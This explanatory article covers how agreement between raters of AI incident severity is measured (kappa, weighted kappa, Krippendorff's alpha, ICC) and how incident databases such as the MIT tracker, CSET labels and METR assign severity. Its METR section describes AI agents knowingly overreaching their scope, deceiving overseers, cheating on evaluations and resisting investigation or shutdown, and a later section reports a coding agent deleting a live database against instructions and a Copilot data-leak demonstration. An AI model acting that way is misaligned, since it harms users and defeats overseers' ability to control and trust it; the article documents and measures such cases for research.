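# Reliability of severity ratings assigned to AI safety incidents

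## What is a severity rating, and how is agreement between raters measured?

A severity rating places a harmful event on an ordered scale according to how bad the harm was, or how bad it could have been. Drug trials and nuclear regulators have used such scales for decades, and organisations that track AI now use them to rate AI incidents, which are events where an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. A rater, who may be a person or a language model, reads the reports of an incident and picks a level, usually using a rubric, a set of written rules that match facts to levels. Comparing ratings across companies or years is only useful if two raters who read the same reports would pick about the same level.

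In an example of attempted fraud, a caller uses a synthetic copy of a young man's voice to tell his grandmother that he is in jail and needs bail money. She goes to her bank to send $40,000, most of her savings, but an employee grows suspicious, phones the grandson and stops the transfer. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical), one rater gives the incident a 1 because nobody lost any money. Another gives it a 3 because the woman would have lost most of her savings if one employee had not been alert.

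Both raters have read the facts correctly, but they differ over whether severity covers the harm that occurred or the harm that nearly occurred, and nobody told them which to rate. A third rater could give a 2 by counting the woman's fright as psychological harm. Sources also disagree on how to classify the event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for a public archive of reported AI harms, uses nearly the same case as an example of near harm, which the archive includes among its incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies near misses separately as AI hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an AI incident but caused no harm.

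### What the rating is for, and what it leaves out

Some organisations rate severity for triage, to decide which incidents to investigate first when staff don't have time for all of them. For that purpose, the ratings only have to put incidents in roughly the right order.

For legal reporting duties, agreement between raters matters far more at the reporting threshold than elsewhere on the scale. The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify the authorities of a "serious incident". In the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, which Perset and Aranda reproduce, the term covers a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A disagreement between raters affects a company's duty to report only when their ratings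 fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Measuring trends is even more demanding, because each severity level must keep the same meaning over time. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project in which language models rate incidents from the AI Incident Database so that policymakers and researchers can follow changes over time. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used its output. If one year's raters grade every incident half a level higher than the previous year's raters would have, the chart will rise even if incidents have not become more severe.

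Severity is easy to confuse with several related ideas, including likelihood. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. A fault that could kill someone once in a million uses is severe but improbable, and a rater who lowers its severity grade because it is improbable has rated risk instead.

The severity of an incident is separate from its cause. Atherton and McGregor count an AI system as "implicated" in an event if the harm would probably not have happened in substantially the same way without it, even if the system was not the main cause. That test decides whether the event belongs in the database, but how much the AI contributed does not affect how severe the harm was. A rater who marks a broken leg as minor because the human driver was mostly at fault has rated the car's contribution instead of the injury.

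Severity is also separate from blame, since a company can be blameless in a death and reckless in an incident that hurt nobody. In the same guide, "implicated" does not mean that a developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

The split between actual and potential harm causes the most trouble, as the bank transfer shows, and the boundary can depend on small details. In Atherton and McGregor's scheme, a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard contained the event. Both robots may have come equally close to the worker, so a rater who scores potential harm could reasonably give them the same level, though only the first would appear in the collection.

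Even raters who agree to score actual harm must combine many aspects of it into one rating. Perset and Aranda reviewed more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments and list eleven dimensions of harm, including its type, the number and kind of those affected, its geographic scale, its reversibility and its duration. To assign a single level, a rater may have to weigh a permanent injury to one person against a small loss to ten thousand. Some harms have no obvious size. One of Atherton and McGregor's examples is an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. It burdened a court and the parties to the case, but caused no injury to grade and perhaps no recorded financial cost. Perset and Aranda call the assessment of seriousness highly dependent on context, allow each jurisdiction its own definition, and leave the matter for further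 discussion.

### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent raters give the same events the same ratings. Self-consistency is how often one rater, human or model, repeats its own rating of the same event. Self-consistency can't be assumed. In a 2012 tutorial on rater agreement in *Biochemia Medica*, McHugh cites a study of repeated bone-density X-ray readings that found reliability coefficients for single readers as low as 0.15 and as high as 0.90.

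A rating is valid if it captures the real severity of the event. Raters can agree and all be wrong. If two people grade a collision from a news story that appeared before the victim died, they may well both choose "moderate injury" and so agree perfectly. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a statistics tutorial in the German medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, states that its methods measure how closely raters agree, not whether their ratings are correct. The same is true of every statistic described below.

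Reliability limits validity. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, starts from classical test theory, in which an observed rating is a true score plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores. The correlation between the ratings and anything else, including the real severity of the incidents, therefore cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. For example, ratings with a reliability of 0.50 can correlate with real severity at about 0.71 at most. This is only an upper limit, so high reliability does not prove validity, but low reliability is enough to rule out a good measurement.

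### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of incidents on which two raters choose the same level. McHugh interprets it as the share of the data that is correct, so that 80% agreement means 20% of the data are wrong. This interpretation is doubtful because raters who agree may share a mistake, and when they disagree, one of them may still be right.

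Percent agreement also has a defect of its own, which is that some agreement comes free. Two raters who never open the reports, and who call nearly everything minor, will agree nearly all the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall mix of levels but assigned them to incidents at random. To calculate $p_e$, the two raters' shares for each level are multiplied together and the products are added up. For example, if rater A calls 70% of incidents minor and 30% severe, while rater B calls 60% minor and 40% severe, then $p_e$ is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If the two agree on 80% of incidents, kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57, which means their agreement beyond chance is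 57% of the maximum possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

McHugh criticizes this correction because $p_e$ estimates chance agreement accurately only if the raters guess on every item, independently and at rates that match their overall mix. Trained raters don't do this, so kappa may subtract too much. McHugh recommends reporting both kappa and percent agreement, and relying on percent agreement when raters are well trained and unlikely to guess. Raters of AI incidents rarely meet that condition. A rater who has to grade a harm from two short news stories is often partly guessing, so the chance correction seems worth keeping.

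### Partial credit: weighted kappa

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a severity scale this is a poor fit, since a rater who chose 1 where a colleague chose 2 has disagreed much less than one who chose 1 against a 4. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, generalised the statistic so that each disagreement counts according to its gravity. Write $O_{ij}$ for the proportion of incidents that rater A places at level $i$ and rater B at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ for the proportion expected by chance, which is A's share for level $i$ times B's share for level $j$. Then

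$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of levels. With these squared weights the statistic goes by the name of quadratic weighted kappa. On a four-level scale, a gap of one level costs 1/9, a gap of two costs 4/9, and a gap of three costs the full 1.

A data set that Landis and Koch (1977) made well known in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* shows how much the weights matter. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, each classified the same 149 Winnipeg patients on a four-point scale for multiple sclerosis: "certain", "probable", "possible", and "doubtful, unlikely or definitely not". They chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%. Plain kappa is 0.21, but quadratic weighted kappa is 0.52, because 64 of the 85 disagreements were only one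 class apart. If "certain" is merged with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful", plain kappa on the two remaining classes is 0.41.

All three numbers are correct, and which one to report depends on what the ratings are for. For a legal threshold, it should be the merged version, with the categories on each side of the legal line combined. Quadratic weights also assume that the steps on a severity scale are equal in size, which may not be true. Few people would say that the step from a bruise to a broken arm is as large as the step from a broken arm to a death.

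### Several raters, missing ratings: Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's statistics compare two raters who have both rated everything. Incident databases seldom work that way. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a coefficient that allows any number of raters and tolerates gaps:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same incident, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole pool. The analyst chooses a distance function to suit the scale. In Krippendorff's worked example, four observers rate twelve items on a five-point scale and leave 7 of the 48 possible ratings blank. Alpha is 0.74 if the analyst treats the categories as unordered names, 0.82 if as ranks, and 0.85 if as numbers with equal steps.

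For ranks, the distance between two levels is the square of the number of ratings between them, including half of the ratings at each of the two levels. The ordinal version is attractive for severity because it does not assume equal steps between levels. However, the distances depend on how often the raters used each level in that sample, so the same disagreement can count more heavily in one set of incidents than in another.

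### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, treats the levels as numbers and asks where the variation in them comes from. For a single rating, in the form that ten Hove and colleagues give for agreement between raters, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{sr}}$$

where $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between incidents, $\sigma^2_r$ the variance between raters in their general strictness, and $\sigma^2_{sr}$ everything left over, including random error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate the idea with invented measurements of six people's spines. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6 / 22.4 = 0.43.

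Koo and Li count ten forms of the ICC, and a reader of severity ratings needs to know which one a study used. Some forms measure consistency and leave out $\sigma^2_r$. If rater A gives ten incidents the levels 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, and rater B rates every incident exactly one level higher, the consistency ICC is 1 and the agreement ICC is 0.69. The consistency ICC is the relevant one for triage, since both raters would send investigators to the same incidents first. It would be badly misleading for a trend if A rated last year's incidents and B rated this year's.

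Other forms describe the average of several raters' ratings. Averaging divides the error variance by the number of raters. In the spine example, the mean of three measurements would have a reliability of 0.69, up from 0.43. A study may honestly report the higher figure, but it applies only if the organisation averages three raters in daily use. If one rater or one model run produces each published rating, the single-rating form is the right one, however many raters took part in the study.

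ten Hove and colleagues add an argument about who the raters are. Textbooks allow an analyst to treat them as "fixed", meaning that these particular people are the only ones of interest. They hold that this is seldom if ever appropriate. Their position fits incident databases well, where staff leave and one model replaces another, and the question of interest is how the next rater will do.

### Words for the numbers

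Most studies describe their coefficient with a word, and for kappa the words usually come from Landis and Koch: below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. They introduced these labels to discuss the neurologists in their study and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". The labels became widely used anyway. On this scale, human agreement on harm severity in MIT's pilot study, a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31, is "fair".

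Other authors use different thresholds. McHugh regards any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate and would place little confidence in results that rest on it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), an article in *The Open Nursing Journal*, takes values above 0.6, McHugh's minimum, as a sign of high agreement. For the ICC, Koo and Li propose 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as the boundaries between poor, moderate, good and excellent reliability, but state that no standard values exist.

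| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | McHugh | Koo and Li (for the ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | fair | inadequate | poor |
| 0.45 | moderate | inadequate | poor |
| 0.65 | substantial | above the floor | moderate |
| 0.85 | almost perfect | above the floor | good |

Researchers can also choose which coefficient to report. According to ten Hove and colleagues, agreement on the same data set can be labelled anywhere from poor to almost perfect depending on the statistic, and a researcher who wants to defend a rating protocol could search for the most flattering one. A claim of "substantial agreement" is therefore of little use without the coefficient's name, its value and a confidence interval.

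### When severe incidents are rare

Most collections of incidents contain many minor events and few severe ones, which can make kappa low even when raters agree on most incidents. Suppose two raters sort 100 incidents into minor and severe. Both call 90 of them minor and 2 of them severe. Of the other 8, each rater calls 4 severe that the other calls minor. They agree on 92% of the incidents. Each rater has called 94 incidents minor and 6 severe, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

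If the two raters instead agree on 46 minor and 46 severe incidents and again disagree on 8, agreement is still 92%, but chance agreement is only 0.50 and kappa is 0.84.

| | Severe incidents rare | Severe incidents common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say minor | 90 | 46 |
| Both say severe | 2 | 46 |
| Raters split | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 0.887 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
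| 95% confidence interval for kappa | −0.07 to 0.65 | 0.73 to 0.95 |

The intervals in the last row use the corrected formula from *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt). When few incidents are severe, kappa is imprecise as well as low. A sample of 100 incidents with only a handful of severe ones is too small to distinguish raters who agree no more than chance would predict from raters whose agreement Landis and Koch would call substantial.

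Statisticians call this a paradox of kappa, and it occurs in practice. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated detection of abnormal laboratory samples in which agreement was 94.2% and kappa was 0.555. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, attributes such results to a flaw in kappa and proposes a more stable alternative, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. On the two sets above, AC1 is 0.91 where severe incidents are rare and 0.84 where they are common.

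Whether the low kappa is a fault depends on what you want to know. Suppose raters each misjudge about 4% of incidents, at random and regardless of type. The same raters, with the same skill, will produce the first column of the table if 2% of the incidents are truly severe and the second if half are. So a kappa from one database does not carry over to another with a different mix of incidents, and in this respect Gwet has a point.

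But the low kappa also reflects a real problem with the "severe" labels. In the first column, each rater is right 96% of the time but calls 6 incidents severe when only 2 are, so about two thirds of the "severe" labels are false alarms. Of the 10 incidents that at least one rater called severe, they agreed on 2. Anyone who wants to count severe incidents or chart them by year depends on those labels, so for them 0.29 is a better guide than 0.91 or 92%, and the full table of counts is better than any of the three.

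### When the sample is small

Weighted kappa has a weakness in small samples, such as ten incidents rated on a four-level scale, because one large disagreement can outweigh everything else.

| Incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The raters differ on three incidents, by one level each time. The squared differences add up to 3, an average of 0.3 per incident. If one pairs every rating by A with every rating by B, which is what chance would do, the average squared difference is 2.3. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3 / 2.3 = 0.87. (The divisor $(k-1)^2$ appears in both averages and cancels.)

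If B rates the last incident 1 instead of 4, the three-level gap adds 9 to the sum of squares, which becomes 12. The observed average is now 1.2, the chance average is 2.0, and weighted kappa is 0.40. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement has fallen from almost perfect to fair.

| Statistic | B rates the last incident 4 | B rates the last incident 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 70% | 60% |
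| Plain kappa | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| ICC, agreement, single rating | 0.88 | 0.43 |

A three-level disagreement sharply lowers every statistic that gives more weight to larger gaps. It lowers plain kappa much less, because plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. MIT acknowledges the same problem in its own sample of ten incidents, where reclassifying one incident shifts an exact-match score by 0.10 and weighted kappa is even more sensitive.

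Careful raters can still differ by three levels. If the tenth incident is the robot that a worker switched off in time, one rater may have scored the death it nearly caused and the other the actual outcome, in which no one was hurt. Any sample of AI incidents will include such cases, but rating more incidents reduces the effect of each one. McHugh sets a minimum of 30 comparisons, and Koo and Li ask for at least 30 varied subjects and three raters. In a sample of 30 incidents with the same proportions as the ten above, one such disagreement would lower weighted kappa from 0.87 to 0.73. In a sample of 100, it would lower it only to 0.83.

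## How do AI incident databases assign severity?

Most collections of AI incidents don't rate severity. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found no severity field in either the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, a repository of "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Where ratings exist, a research group or a language model has usually added them later, based on news stories that others collected.

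### The AI Incident Database and its CSET labels

Each core record in the AI Incident Database gives a title, a description, a date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Outside groups can add labels to these records, and one of the two most prominent sets comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET has written two editions of its labels, and only the first has an overall severity field. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) dates that edition to 2021 and counts 100 incidents labelled with it. The definitions and counts below come from the database's *CSETv0* page.

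| Level | Harm to people | Other harm | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | none specified | minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy | 46 |
| Minor | none specified | limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | injuries but no deaths | material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | a few grave injuries or deaths | significant disruption, regional or wider | 6 |
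| Critical | many deaths | serious disruption, national or global | at most 1 |
| Unclear | | | 16 |

Every level from minor upward also covers harm that nearly happened. A car killing a pedestrian and a car almost killing one are both "severe". The foiled bail-money fraud from the previous section could be rated "moderate", because it nearly caused material damage to the woman's finances. A separate field distinguishes harm from near misses, but it lists 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear, so for almost half the incidents a reader can't tell whether the rated harm happened.

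Another field records deaths in 8 of the 100 incidents. By the definitions, a death makes an incident severe or critical, but only 6 incidents are rated severe and at most one can be critical. At least one fatal incident must therefore have a lower level or the label "unclear".

The second edition, CSETv1, has no overall severity field. The introduction on the first edition's page describes the second, so a visitor could easily mistake the old severity field for a current one. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, peers review the labels, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. The annotators record facts about the incident, and the fields listed in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* include the number of deaths, the number of injuries, and whether those figures are estimates. Every injury adds one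 to the count, however serious it is.

Annotators also classify tangible harm, meaning material harm that an outsider can observe and verify, by whether it occurred. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that misses a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a harm issue. These classes measure how close the harm came to occurring rather than how severe it was, so a scraped knee is a harm event while a narrowly avoided pile-up is only a near miss.

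Hoffmann and Frase leave severity and the spread of harm to a future version of their framework, and describe research into measures for both as ongoing. Disagreement among their annotators suggests why severity is difficult to rate. Annotators agreed most about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm, such as bias or a violation of rights, had occurred at all. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so failed to show the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, and others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Raters who disagree about whether such a harm occurred will also disagree about its severity, whatever scale they use.

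*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced but did not eliminate variation between CSET's annotators, in part because annotators have different cultural and personal experience. The database keeps annotator 1's labels as a separate set, so anyone with both annotators' labels could calculate a kappa for each field. In 2024, only 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the database had these labels.

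### The MIT scale

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model instead of human annotators to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of its severity scale, which added quantifiable criteria to ten harm types from CSET's work. The grid below is the version that the research group MIT FutureTech gave to 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts were forecasting harm from 24 kinds of AI risk up to 2030, not rating past incidents, but their grid draws on the same work by CSET and Mylius.

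| Harm type | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | none to minor injuries | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 1–99 casualties | mass casualties, up to 1 million | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | none, or brief local disruption | moderate to significant local disruption | regional disruption, up to failure of a critical service | regional to national collapse | continental to global collapse |
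| Property | under $10,000 | $10,000–$1M | $1M–$100M | $100M–$10B | $100B–$10T or more |
| Financial loss | under $10,000 | $10,000–$1M | $1M–$100M | $100M–$10B | $100B–$10T or more |
| Environment | none, or minor and reversible | moderate to significant, at least partly reversible | major and long-term, up to a whole ecosystem | ecosystem collapse, irreversible loss of habitat | continental devastation to global collapse |
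| Toxic or malicious content | none to moderately offensive | highly offensive, up to harmful misinformation that reaches thousands | targeted harassment to incitement to violence, thousands affected | large coordinated attacks to mass radicalisation | breakdown of society or of trust and truth worldwide |
| Differential treatment | none to noticeable bias | clear to systemic discrimination | widespread to institutionalised discrimination | systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | systemic oppression worldwide |
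| Human and civil rights | none to limited restrictions | significant to severe restrictions, thousands affected | major to widespread violations, thousands affected | systematic violations to near-total suppression, up to millions affected | complete abolition of rights, up to global catastrophe |
| Democratic norms | none to minor violations | election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | global collapse of democracy |
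| Privacy | none, or a contained breach of basic data | identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | identifiable data of up to 1 million people | over 1 million people, up to collapse of privacy across a society | total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

The numerical bands are wide, and each dollar range from level 2 to level 4 spans a factor of 100. A crash that kills one person and one that kills 99 are both rated 3. The Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which Hoffmann and Frase cite as an algorithmic harm, killed 346 people and would be rated 4, the same as a disaster with hundreds of thousands of victims. Wide bands should help raters agree, since few cases fall near a boundary, but they also give the same rating to very different amounts of harm. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion.

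The scales for other harm types rely on adjectives. Levels 2 and 3 for human and civil rights both involve thousands of people, and raters must distinguish "significant to severe" restrictions from "major to widespread" violations. For differential treatment, the word "systemic" appears at levels 2, 4 and 5. Mylius found that the model's ratings differed from a human's more often for these qualitative types than for quantitative ones. His spot checks across all types suggested that the two ratings differed by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents.

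Mylius's scale is meant to give a relative measure of severity within each type of harm, and Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing in every type. A 3 can stand for a death, a loss of $1 million or the harassment of thousands of people, and nothing in the scale makes these equally bad. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a preset "most severe first" view, which ranks incidents by their highest score in any type. The experts in the forecasting study similarly used the highest level when several types of harm were possible. Taking the highest level is simple, but it assumes that a given level is equally severe in every type.

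### How the tracker applies the scale

The language model processes each incident in two steps. First it reads the raw reports, writes a summary and lists the harms by type. Then, in a separate call, it rates the harms from that structured list alone. Mylius kept the original reports out of the second step because their commentary had contributed to misclassifications. As a result, any fact the first step misses cannot affect the rating. The model also writes a short justification for each decision and gives each incident a confidence rating. The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, which used Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of MIT's pilot study in June 2026.

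*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the data that the project exported on 10 June 2026, which cover 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three ratings for each of the ten harm types: one for direct harm, one for indirect or secondary harm, and one for harm that the rater infers from the account. Each incident therefore has 30 ratings, for a total of 44,940. For example, a 2018 incident that harmed an airplane's passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm.

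Most ratings are low. For direct financial loss, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) are rated 1. But ten are rated 5, which on the grid above means a direct loss of at least $100 billion. That many losses of this size are hard to believe, so either the tracker's working criteria are looser than the forecasting version's, or some of these ratings are wrong. Errors at the top of the scale matter a good deal because so few incidents are there.

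The bottom of the scale is unclear too. Although the grid begins at 1, Giudici and colleagues found ratings of 0 in the export, which they interpreted as no recorded harm. But according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, level 1 already includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. An analyst counting harmless incidents therefore has to decide whether 0 and 1 mean different things.

The choice between direct and inferred harm also affects which harm type looks worst. For each type, Giudici and colleagues calculated a score that rises as the type's ratings move toward the top of the scale. Malicious content scores highest for direct harm (0.36), and financial loss scores highest for inferred harm (0.37).

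The main index from Giudici and colleagues measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five severity levels. It ranks environmental harm first because nearly every incident is at the same level for that type. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported that only one incident had a direct environmental score above 1. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the index could help identify harm types that need closer attention, but they warn that a high value does not indicate greater severity. Their ranking of harm types by this index is nearly the reverse of their ranking by direct severity.

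The tracker now covers 13 types of harm, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse since its first version. New types can raise an incident's highest score but can't lower it, so older figures for "highest severity" are not comparable with newer ones unless the model has rated every incident again. The scale still leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

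The project publishes its ratings in interactive charts, including severity by harm type and year, and in a view of individual incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other, but it also says on its home page, *How is AI harming us?*, that a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

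The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) also starts from news. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) describes it as a collection of clustered news stories with generated data on harm, severity, stakeholders and geography. AIM covers hazards as well as incidents, and a hazard's severity can only be potential, so users of the severity field should separate the two first. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) notes that AIM and the AI Incident Database have the same basic structure but differ in how they find and edit their material. A severity distribution from one should therefore not be used as a substitute for the other's.

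People select AIAAIC's cases from public sources. When Agarwal and Nene reviewed the database in September 2024, it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues. Its harm categories distinguish external harm, to individuals, society or the environment, from internal harm to an organisation's reputation, operations, finances or legal position. These categories, which only premium members could see at the time, describe the kind of harm but not how severe it is. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), includes events that only potentially cause harm.

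Agarwal and Nene propose a severity field for AI incidents in telecommunications and energy, with four levels ranging from low, for a brief slowdown, to critical, for a major nationwide outage. This would suit a network operator, but the levels describe the effect on the service, not on the people who depend on it. An hour's outage could be trivial for most customers but fatal for a patient on a ventilator.

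### METR's list: a rating of conduct

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases, of which 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each incident on two axes:

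- Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope.
- Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or to conceal what it had done.

Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest is for those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Within a tier, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 sets the exact position. The overreach score depends on how difficult a person would have found the same feat, and the deception score on how difficult reliable detection would have been. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's own documentation for Opus 4.7, so the model is partly grading its own conduct. METR publishes the rubric, the prompts and each incident's score.

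Neither axis measures harm. An agent that elaborately hid a pointless shortcut in a test would score high on deception even if nobody lost anything, while one that wiped a hospital's records by mistake would not be on the list, because it did not knowingly act against its user. METR's scores therefore help assess how far agents can be trusted, but a rise in them does not directly indicate more damage. The 44 cases are also not a representative sample. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and after a quick review it chose the 18 most interesting. It also notes that many public accounts contain little detail, which makes them harder to grade.

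### The Agent Incident Registry: harm, yes or no

Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for AI agents, take nearly the opposite approach and use no severity scale in their registry. It holds 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026, and each must have a source and a verbatim quotation that supports it. The central outcome field records only whether a real party suffered a real consequence, which happened in 184 records (38%).

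Two examples show how the registry separates realised harm from demonstrated weakness. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to make no changes, and the registry classifies this as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak data, but there was no documented harm to customers, so the registry classifies this as a demonstrated weakness. This distinction requires less judgment than a five-level scale, but it doesn't separate major harms from minor ones.

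One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues explain that they do not report inter-rater agreement because the second reviewer could see the first labels. That is the right decision, because reviewers tend to agree with labels they have already seen.

| Source | Who rates | Evidence | Scale | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
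| AI Incident Database, core record | nobody | public reports, mostly news | no severity field | the records |
| CSET labels, first edition | CSET | the same reports | negligible to critical, near harm included | labels for 100 incidents |
| CSET labels, second edition | two annotators, then peer review | the same reports | no overall severity; counts of deaths and injuries, and whether harm occurred | labels, charts |
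| MIT tracker | language model | the same reports, through a structured summary | 1 to 5 for each harm type, ten types at first and now 13 | charts, scores for each incident |
| OECD monitor | the monitor's own process | clustered news stories | a severity field | severity data with each event |
| AIAAIC | curators sort harm by kind | public sources | no severity field | harm categories for premium members only (2024) |
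| METR | METR, then Claude Opus 4.7 within a tier | own evaluations, company documents | four tiers each for overreach and deception | rubric, prompts, scores |
| Agent Incident Registry | one curator, then a reviewer who sees the labels | public sources with a supporting quotation | realised harm, yes or no | records and coding rules |

### What the editors cannot find out

Every rating in the table depends on what somebody chose to publish. Paeth and colleagues, who draw on seven years of editing the AI Incident Database, distinguish facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. A fact is unavailable if, for example, a company knows how many customers a fault affected but doesn't publish the figure. It is unattainable if nobody knows it, because the system's logs were inadequate or somebody destroyed them. Mandatory reporting would help only with unavailable facts.

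Severity scales depend on the number of people harmed, which is often missing. Kumar and colleagues planned to record bands of financial loss and whether the damage was reversible, but their sources covered both too poorly to use. Databases also treat missing information differently. CSET's first edition had an "unclear" label, which 16 of the 100 incidents received. MIT's five levels have no equivalent, so an incident with no harm and an incident whose harm nobody reported can both be rated 1. Only the confidence rating and the notes on missing information would show the difference.

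Developers also rarely publish technical details of how a system worked or what went wrong. This matters most for potential harm, because a rater judging how bad a near miss could have been needs to know what would have stopped the system and how many other users were running the same version. Causes are uncertain too, because nobody observed what would have happened without the AI. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, another set of labels in the database, marks each entry as "known" or "potential", but none of the severity scales above has such a marker on each level.

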